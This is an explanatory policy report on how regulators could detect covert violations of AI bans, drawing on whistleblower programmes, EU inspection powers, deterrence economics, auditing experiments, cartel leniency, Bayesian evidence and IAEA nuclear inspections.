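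A leak like Clearview's would allow a similar calculation for AI, because the leaked records covered agencies whether or not anyone suspected them. If journalists had already identified 180 (another invented number) of the 1,803 agencies, the detection rate before the leak would have been about 10%.

### What makes insiders speak

Employees who expose wrongdoing often face retaliation. In the fraud cases where the employee's name was public, 82% of employees said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. BuzzFeed's source stayed anonymous for fear of retribution. Employers may still work out who an anonymous insider is, so insiders also need legal protection.

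Rewards give insiders a reason to take the risk of reporting. Under the American False Claims Act, someone who reports fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Healthcare companies receive a lot of government money, so their employees can often use this law. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare but only 14% elsewhere, though healthcare may differ in other ways too.

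*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) compared periods and places in which American courts interpreted the False Claims Act more or less generously. Stronger incentives for whistleblowers led to more lawsuits, and the government joined a larger share of them. If the rewards had mainly attracted weak claims, that share should have fallen.

The SEC's programme pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010 (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). On the same terms, a €2 million fine for breaking an AI ban would earn the informant €200,000 to €600,000. That might persuade a call-centre technician, but it may not compensate a senior AI engineer for a lost career. If the violator is a city police force that pays no fine, the informant would get nothing.

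### Protection in the EU and the United States

The EU's AI Office has a confidential Whistleblower Tool for reports of illegal conduct (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). It opened in November 2025, and users can answer the office's questions anonymously. The office added 38 staff in summer 2026. During an investigation, the Commission can also interview a company's employees. The number of reports does not appear to be public, so it is impossible to judge how well the tool works.

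The tool is most useful to people who work for AI developers. A call-centre employee would normally go to a national authority instead. Since August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and they can go to the authorities without telling the employer first. An employer that dismisses someone who made a report has to prove that it had another reason. The directive doesn't require member states to offer rewards.

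In the United States, protection depends on which law the employer has broken. Someone who reported a secret AI system would qualify for an SEC reward only if the company had also broken securities law, for example by lying to investors about the system. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would protect people who report AI-related violations and dangers more generally.

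California's general employment law protects workers who report suspected lawbreaking to the government. SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, adds protection for employees who manage the most serious safety risks at leading developers, and requires the largest developers to give them an anonymous way to report problems internally. From 2027, the state's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of whistleblower reports under the law. These summaries should provide some of the first official figures on such reports.

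### False reports

A channel that accepts anonymous accusations will receive bad ones. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and more than 14,000 came from just two people. A disgruntled employee or a competitor might also invent a violation to trigger an investigation.

Officials can handle a large volume of tips more easily if they sort them by how easy they are to check. An inspector can't act on "My company uses illegal AI", but can quickly confirm or reject a tip that names the software, the server and the team whose calls are analysed. Such a detailed tip is also hard to fake convincingly. The EU directive protects people who reasonably believed what they reported, even if they were wrong, but requires penalties for those who knowingly lie.

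Companies and governments may also fear that employees will reveal trade or military secrets under the pretext of reporting a violation. Baker and colleagues therefore propose whistleblower programmes in which staff report privately to the verifiers and only about violations of the agreed rules.

### Small teams in which the source is obvious

The chance that somebody speaks depends heavily on how many people know. If each of them independently has a probability p of reporting the violation in a given year, then

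chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p) ^ (number of people who know)

If each person who knows about a violation has a 0.5% chance of disclosing it, the chance that at least one does is 78% for a call centre where 300 people know and 5% for a team of ten engineers. The real difference is probably larger, because a manager can choose ten people for their loyalty, and each of them knows they would be one of few suspects. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but think their effectiveness is unclear for this reason.

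One remedy is for inspectors to interview every employee separately, so that the employer can't tell which of them revealed anything. Scher estimates that the people capable of advancing the most powerful AI probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for regular interviews to be practical. Scher also suggests that companies periodically submit a statement, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, that no forbidden research is under way. An employee who would never have contacted a regulator might still refuse to sign a false statement, although a company could choose signatories who don't know about the research.

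Automation could weaken all of these ways of detecting violations. Scher expects AI systems to take over much of AI research, which would leave fewer people who know about a secret project. One engineer might violate Amodei's proposed waiting period by giving an instruction to a model, with no human colleague to notice.

### States that punish disclosure

A government that breaks a treaty can treat the person who reveals the violation as a traitor. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who gave a British newspaper photographs of Israel's secret nuclear plant in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. An international body's promise of protection means little to someone whose own government can arrest them.

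Scher mainly proposes secure anonymous channels and asylum, including for the whistleblower's family. Asylum helps only people who can leave, and a government could keep the staff of a secret project from travelling. There is a precedent for interviews in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to question staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee such interviews to prevent misconduct. That would protect researchers from foreign interrogators, but few would admit to a secret state project in front of their own government's officials.

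Leaders could also publicly order officials to report forbidden projects, even those a superior had approved. James Schlesinger did something similar as CIA director in 1973, when he told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Such an order would give hesitant officials some protection, but a leader who had personally approved the secret project could also issue one.

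## Inspections, penalties and deterrence

An inspector can question staff and examine a company's computers without waiting for an insider to come forward. Inspections can also deter other companies if their managers think a visit is likely and the fine would hurt. In the EU, the effect will depend on the authorities' powers and staff, and even more on whether inspectors recognise a banned use when they see one.

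### What inspectors may demand

The AI Act takes most of its inspection powers from Regulation 2019/1020, an EU law written mainly for physical products such as toys and machinery. It lets market surveillance authorities demand documents, make unannounced inspections and buy samples under a false identity. The European Commission's *Article 74*, the amended text of the Act's main rules on market surveillance, applies these powers to AI systems and lets officials inspect systems and obtain samples remotely. An official investigating a suspected nudification website could therefore subscribe from the office under a false name.

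Providers of high-risk systems must give the authorities full access to their documentation and to the data they used to train and test the system. An authority can get the source code only if it gives reasons and needs the code to assess whether a high-risk system meets the Act's technical requirements. It must also have exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's documents and data, or found them insufficient. For emotion recognition software, those technical requirements apply only from 2 December 2027, so an authority would struggle to justify a request before then.

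Inspectors would rarely be able to settle such a case from the code, because a program that scores voices has the same code whether a call centre runs it on callers or on its own agents. They need the settings, the recordings and the stored scores, which the employer usually controls.

The European Union's 2026 amendments specify in more detail what the Commission's AI Office can do on a company's premises. Its officials can copy records in any form, seal rooms, ask staff for explanations, and call on the police if someone obstructs them. If a national judge has to authorise the visit, the judge can check that it is not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot review whether it is necessary or demand the Office's case file. The Office can also order a company to explain its AI systems and give access to them.

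The Office's most useful power against a covert violator may be the order to keep data. An employer can switch off a mood-detection feature in seconds, whereas a foam maker using a banned gas has to get rid of drums of it. The Office must notify a company when it formally opens an investigation, and a guilty company could then start deleting records. But the Office can order the company to keep them before it opens the investigation.

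The Office can also begin with what the law calls a simple request, which a company is free to ignore. A company that replies can be fined if its answer is misleading. A refusal does not prove a violation, but asking takes the Office little effort, and it can follow up with a binding decision.

### Who inspects whom, and with what staff

The AI Office's responsibility for a system covers the provider, and it covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. Suppose a call centre scores its agents' moods with an assistant made by the developer of the underlying model. The AI Office would investigate the developer, and a national authority would investigate the call centre. The developer may have the usage logs that would prove the case against the call centre, so the two authorities would need to cooperate.

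If a national authority suspects a company that falls under the AI Office, it can ask the Office to investigate. The request has to name the company and give well-founded reasons. The Office then has up to four months to decide whether to act.

These requests go through a national contact point, which many countries were slow to name. Marcelin's (2026) briefing for the European Parliament, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, found that in March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 member states. Some of the other countries may already have had officials at work, but their colleagues abroad would not have known whom to contact.

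The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Their main task is to assess the most powerful general-purpose models, so they are not extra staff for workplace inspections. A panel of 60 independent experts advises both the Office and the national authorities, as the European Commission announced in August. These experts could help inspectors understand a system, but they don't increase the number of inspections.

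The Office has also described "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool with providers of general-purpose models, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). This is sensible when a company has misread the rules, but a company that is hiding something would learn what the Office wants to know and have time to prepare.

### Denmark's first inspections

Denmark was among the first countries to use its powers. In September 2026 its Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections of prohibited AI practices, which covered telemarketing and other sectors.

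Denmark's *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (Folketinget, 2025), which supplements the EU rules, allows inspectors to enter business premises at any time without a court order if the visit is necessary to check compliance. They can test an AI system on the spot and bring independent experts. Anyone who refuses them information or blocks a test can be fined, even if no banned system is found.

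The act divides supervision of the bans among three bodies. The Agency for Digital Government covers manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, the mass collection of images of faces from the internet, and emotion recognition at work and in schools. The data protection agency covers the bans on predicting whether individuals will commit crimes and on using biometric data to infer traits such as religion. The courts' administration checks the courts' use of AI outside their judicial work.

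An inspector who finds suspicious software at a telemarketing firm must still establish how the firm uses it. According to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's main guide to the bans, *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, they mostly concern particular uses of otherwise lawful systems.

The ban on emotion recognition depends on fine distinctions. It covers emotions such as joy, grief and embarrassment, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Forbudt brug af AI*, a leaflet for businesses. Tiredness and pain don't count because they are physical states. A program that shows a manager that an agent's "energy" fell during the afternoon is therefore allowed under this ban if it measures tiredness, but illegal if it measures sadness. Both measurements could rely on the same slow, quiet speech, and the vendor chooses what to call the result. The ban also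 applies only to programs that use biometric data, such as a voice or a facial expression, so one that infers an agent's mood solely from the words in a transcript appears to fall outside it.

Examining the software is not enough to prove a breach of the ban on manipulation. According to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, a system breaches the ban only if it uses a forbidden technique, gets people to do something they would not otherwise have done, and causes significant harm. An inspector might find a sales program that picks out anxious customers and pressures them. To prove the other two conditions, the agency would have to find out what those customers bought and what it cost them.

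A separate duty to inform people about emotion recognition may be easier to enforce. Since August 2026, businesses that use the technology lawfully have had to tell the people exposed to it. A call centre that tells an inspector it analyses only callers should be able to show the notice those callers receive. If it can't, it has either broken the duty to inform or is lying about whose voices it analyses. The authority can pursue the missing notice while it investigates the possible lie.

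National authorities must report to the Commission every year on the prohibited practices that occurred and the measures they took. These reports should eventually give a better count of violations than press coverage can, although Article 74 doesn't require the Commission to publish them.

### What 300 inspections can find

Suppose 10,000 firms could be breaking a ban, 1% of them are doing so, and an authority inspects 300 firms chosen at random. If every visit to a violator exposes the violation, the chance of catching at least one violator is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If inspectors detect only half of the violations at the firms they visit, each visit has a 0.5% chance of exposing one, and the chance of catching at least one violator falls to 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%.

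The authority would probably have a case to announce, but each violator would run little risk of being caught. Inspectors would visit about three of the 100 violators that year, so each one's risk would be 3% if inspectors never missed a violation and 1.5% if they missed half. At 1.5% a year, a firm that broke the ban for five years would still have a 93% chance of never being caught.

Random inspections can also be used to estimate what share of firms are violating the ban. If inspectors never missed a violation and found none in 300 inspections, the authority could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of firms were violating the ban. If inspectors missed half of all violations, the authority could only be that confident that the share was below 2%.

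An authority needs to know how often its inspectors miss violations. It could send them to a test office where colleagues have switched on a banned feature, and see how many find it. Training might be a cheap way to catch more violators. Raising the share of violations that inspectors recognize from 25% to 50% doubles each violator's risk of being caught, just as doubling the number of inspections would.

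### When breaking a ban pays

The economist Gary Becker treated offenders as people who weigh costs against benefits in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In the simplest version of the theory, breaking a rule pays when

gain > probability of punishment × penalty

The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. With a 1.5% annual chance of punishment, a €35 million fine has an expected cost of €525,000 a year. A firm that gains more than that each year from the banned system would profit on average, even if every caught violator paid €35 million.

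Small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two limits, as *Art. 99 AI Act*, an edition of the law by the German data protection consultancy DATUREX, notes. Under the EU definition, these firms have fewer than 250 workers and stay below certain financial thresholds. The 2026 amendments extended the lower limit to somewhat larger firms, but not for prohibited practices. The maximum fine therefore jumps between the first two rows of this table, which uses invented firms.

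| Firm | Maximum fine | Expected cost at 3% risk | Expected cost at 1.5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 workers, €10 million turnover | €700,000 | €21,000 | €10,500 |
| 300 workers, €15 million turnover | €35 million | €1.05 million | €525,000 |
| Large company, €10 billion turnover | €700 million | €21 million | €10.5 million |

Actual fines may be far lower. No authority is likely to fine the second firm more than twice its yearly turnover, because the law requires penalties to be proportionate. The amount depends partly on how serious the violation was, whether it was deliberate, and whether the company cooperated, according to *Article 99 Penalties*. If the second firm expected a fine of €1 million, the expected cost at 1.5% risk would be €15,000 a year. Mood detection would cover that if it were worth €50 a year for each of the 300 workers.

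The formula leaves out some costs that could matter more to a firm than the fine. An order to stop would waste whatever the firm had spent on the system. The AI Office must publish its decisions with the companies' names, and Danish authorities may publish theirs, so a violator could also lose customers and staff. On the other hand, a manager who has never heard of an inspection may assume that the risk is zero.

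A company under investigation must also decide whether to lie. The maximum fine for misleading an authority is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, much less than the maximum for the violation itself, so a guilty company might take the risk. Refusing to cooperate with the AI Office can cost more, because the Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of refusal. For the large company in the table, that is about €1.4 million a day. At that rate, a year of refusal would cost 5% of annual turnover, and a separate fine of up to 3% could bring the total above the 7% maximum for the violation.

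### Whether bigger fines would deter more

In Becker's formula, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of punishment. Raising a maximum fine costs a government almost nothing, whereas inspectors need salaries, so under this formula large fines seem to be a cheaper deterrent than more inspections.

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed research on crime in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and found much stronger evidence that people respond to the certainty of getting caught than to the severity of the punishment. Lengthening already long prison sentences seems to deter few additional crimes.

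Most of that research concerns individuals who commit offences such as theft and assault. A company with lawyers and accountants may pay closer attention to the size of a fine than a burglar does to the length of a sentence. But the maximum fines for AI violations are already high, and most employers probably have a very low chance of being inspected. More inspections, or better-targeted ones, seem more likely to change their behaviour than raising the maximum fines.

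### Auditors and inspectors in Gujarat

The best experiments on inspecting firms come from the Indian state of Gujarat, where high-polluting factories must submit yearly reports from private auditors. Traditionally, the factories chose and paid their auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this for a random group of factories.

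For one group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of their measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other factories kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the reported readings were suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories responded by polluting less. The changes were introduced together, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed.

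The lesson about who pays auditors probably applies to AI too, because an auditor who needs repeat business has a reason to please the client whatever the product. The EU's rules partly reflect this lesson. The AI Office can appoint independent auditors itself and recover its costs from companies that break the rules. For high-risk systems under the Office's supervision that need an outside assessment before sale, the Commission assigns the work to an assessment body, but the provider still pays that body directly.

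The repeat measurements are harder to copy in AI audits. A second engineer can measure emissions from the same chimney and compare the readings. But two auditors who examine the same mood-detection program might disagree in good faith about whether it measures sadness or tiredness, so a disagreement would not show that one of them was corrupt. The authority would first need to give its auditors clear tests, such as a set of recordings on which a program that detects sadness should give different scores from one that detects tiredness.

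The second Gujarat experiment tested whether more inspections would help. Duflo and colleagues report in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) that the regulator doubled the inspection rate at a random half of 960 factories, but compliance rose only slightly.

The likely reason is that the extra visits went to factories chosen at random. When the regulator's staff chose which factories to visit, they concentrated on the ones they suspected most. Half of all factories received less than one visit a year, while the ones staff expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters, and the regulator usually kept its harshest penalties, such as closing a factory, for extreme cases. Most factories therefore had little to fear from an extra visit.

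Duflo and colleagues used the results to build a model of how factories and the regulator behave. It suggests that inspections the regulator targeted reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about which factories were polluting.

Targeting could make a much larger difference with AI bans, if an authority had good enough information. In the earlier example, a test flags 585 of 10,000 firms, including 90 of the 100 violators. An authority that made its 300 visits at random among the flagged firms would reach about 46 violators instead of three. If inspectors recognised only half of the violations at the firms they visited, a violator's average risk of detection would still rise from 1.5% to about 23%.

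Nobody has shown that such an accurate test exists for hidden workplace AI. Violators could also learn what triggers it, and the ten it misses would face no risk. An authority should therefore keep some random visits, which also provide the only fair estimate of the base rate.

Inspectors enforcing an AI ban would probably detect violations less reliably than the inspectors in Gujarat did. Smoke has a legal limit, and an inspector with the right instrument can tell whether a factory exceeds it. If inspectors often miss violations of an AI ban, extra visits could even weaken deterrence, because managers would learn not to worry about inspections.

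### Leniency for the first to confess

Competition authorities also raise the chance of detection by making violators afraid of each other. Companies in a cartel secretly agree to fix prices, and each could prove the case against the rest. In 1993 the US Department of Justice expanded its leniency policy, under which the first member to confess can escape prosecution. This gives every member a reason to confess before another does.

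In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), the economist Nathan Miller used 20 years of American cartel cases to test the effect of leniency. Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so Miller worked out how the number of discoveries should change over time. If leniency exposes cartels, discoveries should jump soon after it begins. If it also discourages new ones, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because there are fewer cartels to find.

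The cases followed both parts of this pattern. Using a model, Miller estimates that leniency made the authorities 62% more likely to detect a cartel and reduced the rate at which new cartels formed by 59%. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, and something else could have caused part of the later fall, but the whole pattern is hard to explain if leniency had no effect.

The AI Act has no comparable promise of immunity. Cooperation can reduce a fine, but a company considering confessing can't know by how much. The AI Office can also close a case by accepting a company's commitment to comply, and the article on commitments doesn't exclude prohibited practices. Unlike leniency, this option doesn't require the company to confess first or give evidence against anyone else. A violator could wait until the Office catches it and then offer to stop, which would weaken the deterrent if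 the Office readily accepted such offers.

Leniency could still help with violations that involve several organisations. If a vendor secretly switches on mood detection for 50 employers, any of them could expose the vendor, and the vendor could expose them all. If the first to come forward paid no fine, each would have to worry that another would report first. The same approach might work on the brokers, freight companies and front companies that smuggle chips. But an employer that builds its own mood detector and runs it on its own server has no accomplice who could report it.

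## Combining weak signals into a case

No known test is very accurate at identifying employers that secretly break an AI ban, so an authority has to rely on weaker evidence, such as an invoice or a complaint. Several weak signals can add up to a strong case, but they can also look much stronger together than they are if they all have the same innocent explanation.

### Multiplying the odds

The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. If 2% of call centres secretly score their agents' moods, the odds that a randomly chosen one does so are 2 to 98, or about 0.02. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

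odds after the signal = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a violator is to show the signal than a compliant call centre. Suppose 60% of violators have an invoice for mood-detection software, as do 5% of compliant call centres, which use it lawfully on callers (all the numbers in this example are invented). The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 5 = 12. The invoice raises the odds of a violation from 2/98, a probability of 2%, to 2/98 × 12 = 0.245, a probability of 0.245 ÷ 1.245, or about 20%.

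Then an agent complains to the authority that software is scoring her mood. If such complaints arise at 50% of violators and 5% of compliant firms, the likelihood ratio is 10. The odds of a violation rise to 2.45 and the probability to about 71%.

Counting firms gives the same answer. Of 10,000 call centres, 200 are violators and 9,800 are compliant. The invoice turns up at 120 violators and 490 compliant firms. Half of those violators and 5% of those compliant firms also have a complaint, which leaves 60 violators and about 25 compliant firms. Of the roughly 85 firms with both signals, 71% are therefore violators.

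This assumes that complaints are as rare at compliant firms with the software as at those without it, which is probably false. An agent may mistake the caller's mood score on her screen for her own, so one lawful purchase can cause both the invoice and the complaint. If 25% of the compliant firms with the software have a complaint, the complaint's ratio among firms with an invoice is 50 ÷ 25 = 2, and the probability rises only from 20% to 33%. If the authority found the vendor's record of the same sale instead of a complaint, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 20%.

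Investigators also have to count the signals they looked for and didn't find, because someone who searches ten databases and reports only the two hits can make almost any firm look guilty. If the authority finds an invoice but no agent complains, the ratio for the missing complaint is 50 ÷ 95 = 0.53, and the probability falls from 20% to about 11%.

The base rate matters just as much, and nobody knows it for any of the Article 5 bans. Together, the invoice and an independent complaint give a 55% probability of a violation if the base rate is 1%, and 86% if it is 5%. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), a paper on hidden AI use in academic publishing, therefore recommends that a report on a suspected violation state its starting assumptions, the evidence used and missing, and the resulting probability. Its example, which gives a 0.38 probability of forbidden drafting and warns that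 the method is less reliable for short texts, is much more useful to an editor than the words "AI detected".

### Why 71% justifies a visit but not a fine

Of 100 firms with a 71% probability of violation, about 29 are innocent. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. An authority should act if

probability of violation > harm of acting against an innocent firm ÷ (that harm + harm of leaving a violator alone)

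If leaving a violator alone is nine times as harmful as a needless inspection, the authority should inspect when the probability of a violation is above 10% (1 ÷ 10). If fining an innocent firm is 19 times as harmful as letting a violator off, it should fine only when that probability is above 95% (19 ÷ 20).

Courts don't use such percentages, but EU competition law makes a similar distinction. To inspect a company, the European Commission needs "sufficiently serious indicia", meaning grounds for a reasonable suspicion rather than proof, according to an analysis of recent judgments on LexBlog. When it decides whether a company has broken the law, it must give the company the benefit of any reasonable doubt, according to the presentation *To fine, or not to fine* (2025).

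The European Commission's inspection of the tyre maker Michelin began with very weak signals. The Commission ran software over several hundred thousand earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, to look for pairs of words that might indicate price coordination. The search pointed to the tyre industry. Officials then read the passages themselves and found statements such as "we want to send a signal". In 2025, the EU's General Court accepted this method, mainly because of the manual reading. But it annulled the part of the inspection that concerned an earlier period, for which the Commission had no comparable statements.

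One good source may also be enough. In the Red Bull case, the court held that a coherent written complaint from another company in the market can justify an inspection by itself. The complaint was 80 pages long, and the Commission had tested it by asking for five further submissions. Red Bull has appealed. If courts apply the same principles to AI, an authority could use software to search vendors' customer lists, as long as officials checked the results, but evidence of mood detection in 2027 might not entitle the authority to search for violations in 2025.

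The inspection itself can supply the missing certainty. Suppose inspectors find mood scores stored under agents' names at half of the violators they visit, and wrongly believe they have found them at one in 1,000 compliant firms. A find then has a likelihood ratio of 500 and raises the probability of a violation from 71% to 99.9%. Because the inspectors miss half of violators, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 55%, which is too high to close the case.

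### From cheap signals to costly ones

An authority can check 10,000 call centres against a vendor's customer list but can't visit them all, so it makes sense to start with checks that take little work per firm and save inspections for the firms that remain. In the example, the invoice reduces the list to 610 firms and the complaint to 85, if the signals are independent. But 140 of the 200 violators drop off the list before an inspector visits anyone.

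Very weak signals add little, even when they are easy to collect. Scher suggests that unreliable methods such as lie detectors could still prompt further investigation. But if 60% of liars and 40% of honest people fail the test, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and a failed test raises the probability that someone is lying from 2% to only 3%.

Baker and colleagues write that if the evidence stayed ambiguous, verifiers of an international agreement could ask for an explanation, then examine the suspicious site or staff more intensively, then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases, they could demand that the country switch off some or all of its AI computing clusters during the investigation. They could also impose part of a penalty without proof, which would deter a country from splitting a large violation into many ambiguous ones. That may be defensible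 between rival governments, but penalizing companies on a 71% probability of guilt would mean knowingly punishing 29 innocent firms in every 100.

Asking for an explanation takes little effort but warns a violator. In the Michelin case, the court accepted that the Commission could skip a written request if the company might destroy evidence. An authority should therefore finish the checks that the suspect is unlikely to notice, such as online searches and talks with an informant, before it sends a written request.

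Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, compare a combination of methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the others. The comparison has the same weakness as the odds calculation, because one form of evasion can defeat every method. For example, a loyal team of ten with a single server can escape satellites, power meters, customs records and whistleblower programmes.

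### How nuclear inspectors combine evidence

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience building such cases. Countries with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must declare their nuclear material, and the agency must verify that the declarations are correct and complete (IAEA, 2013). Checking that a declaration is complete means searching for whatever the government left out, which is the same problem as finding a covert violation.

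The IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* lists three sources of information: what the government reports, what the agency's checks find, and other material such as satellite images, scientific papers and information from third parties. The government's reports supply most of the information. Analysts look for contradictions between the sources.

Combining weak signals worked in Iran. In August 2002 the media reported a large underground nuclear site at Natanz, and the following February Iran declared two uranium enrichment plants there. It also admitted that a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran had made parts for enrichment centrifuges, but insisted that nobody had tested them with nuclear material.

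The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (June 2003) gives reasons to doubt Iran's declarations. A supplier country had confirmed that Iran received uranium in 1991, a transfer Iran had never reported. Inspectors also noticed that one cylinder from that shipment was too light, and Iran said that 1.9 kilograms of uranium gas had escaped through leaking valves.

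Iran at first refused to let inspectors take samples at the workshop. When inspectors did take samples in August 2003, they found particles of enriched uranium that didn't match anything in Iran's declared stock, according to the IAEA's November 2003 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with the 1.9 kilograms of gas that had supposedly leaked. Each piece of evidence might have had an innocent explanation, but no single innocent explanation covered them all, because they came from journalists, a foreign government, a light cylinder and a laboratory.

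The same particles were much weaker evidence for the more serious accusation that Iran was working towards weapons-grade uranium. Some were highly enriched, a possible sign of such work, but Iran said these had arrived on imported equipment, and in August 2005 diplomats told AFP (2005) that the IAEA had reached the same conclusion. An investigator therefore needs a separate likelihood ratio for each accusation.

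The system failed in Syria, where the IAEA did not discover that the government was building a secret reactor near Deir Ezzor before Israel bombed the site in September 2007. The agency's head did not tell its board until June 2008 that it had received information about the site. By then Syria had cleared away the ruins. Syria allowed one visit that month and then stopped cooperating over the site.

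The agency had to combine the remaining evidence. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) found that the building was similar in size to a North Korean reactor. The site's river pumps could have cooled such a reactor, and before the bombing they had no connection to the water treatment plant that Syria said they served. Samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria had also bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that helps concrete block radiation. Syria said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as acid filtration.

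The report concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and noted that absolute proof of compliance or violation is impossible. It could not assess three other suspected sites. Inspectors were still looking for a definitive answer in 2025, when they found more uranium traces, The New Arab reported. In July 2026, after a change of government, Syria's new authorities reported a hidden site, where the IAEA found about 73 tonnes of uranium metal, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods (Zappei, 2026, *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*). The 2011 conclusion was right, but it came more than three years after the bombing and took another fifteen years to confirm.

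An AI authority lacks the declarations that the IAEA starts with. The particles at the Tehran workshop were revealing because they contradicted what Iran had declared, but employers don't have to declare that they aren't scoring their agents' moods. Inspectors could get such a statement without advance warning by asking the manager on arrival, before they examined the server. A stored mood score for an agent would then contradict the manager's statement.

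### Applying the sequence to three bans

A case against a call centre for using banned emotion recognition would probably begin with an employee's complaint or a technician's tip. The authority could then check whether the employer is on the software vendor's customer list. Scores stored under employees' names could prove the breach. So could the vendor's usage logs if the software runs in the cloud, where the employer can't easily delete them. An employer would be hardest to catch if it ran its own program on its own server and showed managers a live score that nobody saved. Inspectors would then have to arrive while the program was running, or persuade a manager to talk.

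A search of app stores or advertisements would usually find a nudification app run from abroad quickly, and a recorded test purchase could prove what it does. The odds calculation matters more for finding the owner. If the payment, hosting and advertising accounts all name the same London company, they may be closer to one signal than three, because one hired front man may have opened them all. Even if the authority identifies the real owner, it may be unable to collect a fine in a country that won't cooperate, but it can still press app stores, hosts and payment firms to cut the app off.

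To detect internal use of a new frontier model during Amodei's proposed waiting period, officials would judge the starting odds of a violation for each of a few known companies, rather than use a measured base rate. Kwon and Casper point out that New York's law requires large developers to register, so officials know which companies to watch but not which systems those companies run.

An insider would probably provide the first signal, at considerable personal risk. Beri and Baker (2026) found that only 13% of the past whistleblowers they studied had reported anonymously and that 57 to 67% had suffered retaliation. Scher also lists tests for unexplained gains in a model's abilities. A successor model would be suspicious if it were better than the company's declared work could explain, but the waiting period would be over by the time anyone could test it.

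Access logs could prove the breach if they showed the new model writing code for its successor during the wait. To see the logs in time, a regulator would probably need staff inside the company. Scher proposes full-time auditors, like the inspectors the nuclear regulator has kept at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. With so few companies to cover, this would be affordable.

The auditors would still need a clear rule. Kwon and Casper note that California and New York regulate "extensive" internal use without defining it. An engineer who has the new model improve some training code might be testing its abilities or building the next model, and the logs could look the same. Monitoring the company's chips wouldn't show which it was either, because developing new methods can take very few chips. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed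 the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s.

| Signal | Mood detection in a call centre | Nudification app run from abroad | Internal use of a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate traces | None | Weak: images rarely identify the app | None |
| Chips and power | None | None | Weak: busy chips could be running any model |
| Trade, payment and hosting records | Useful lead: vendor's customer list | Best route to the owner | Little use |
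| Outside tests | Show only what the software can do | **Likely first**, and **could prove the breach** | Too late: possible only after release |
| Insiders and complaints | **Likely first** | Useful: victims may name the app | **Likely first** |
| Inspections | **Could prove the breach**: stored scores | Possible only if the owner is within reach | **Could prove the breach**: access logs |
| Remaining gap | Own server, no saved scores | Owner in an uncooperative country | Unclear line between testing and use |

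### What monitoring costs those who comply

Most people and firms that come under suspicion will be innocent. In the call-centre example, 490 of the 610 firms with an invoice had done nothing wrong. An inspection disrupts a firm's work, and news of it could drive customers away. In the Michelin case, the court found that the part of the inspection based on speculation had violated the company's right to respect for its premises, according to Mondaq's *Fishing expedition or legitimate dawn raid*.

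The main safeguard is to require stronger evidence for more intrusive steps. Baker and colleagues also suggest rewarding whistleblowers only if someone can independently confirm their allegations, which would discourage invented ones. The strongest objection is that officials can adjust the calculation to get the answer they want, since assuming a higher base rate raises a firm's probability of guilt without any new evidence. An authority could limit this by committing to a base rate before it looks at any firm and updating it from random inspections.

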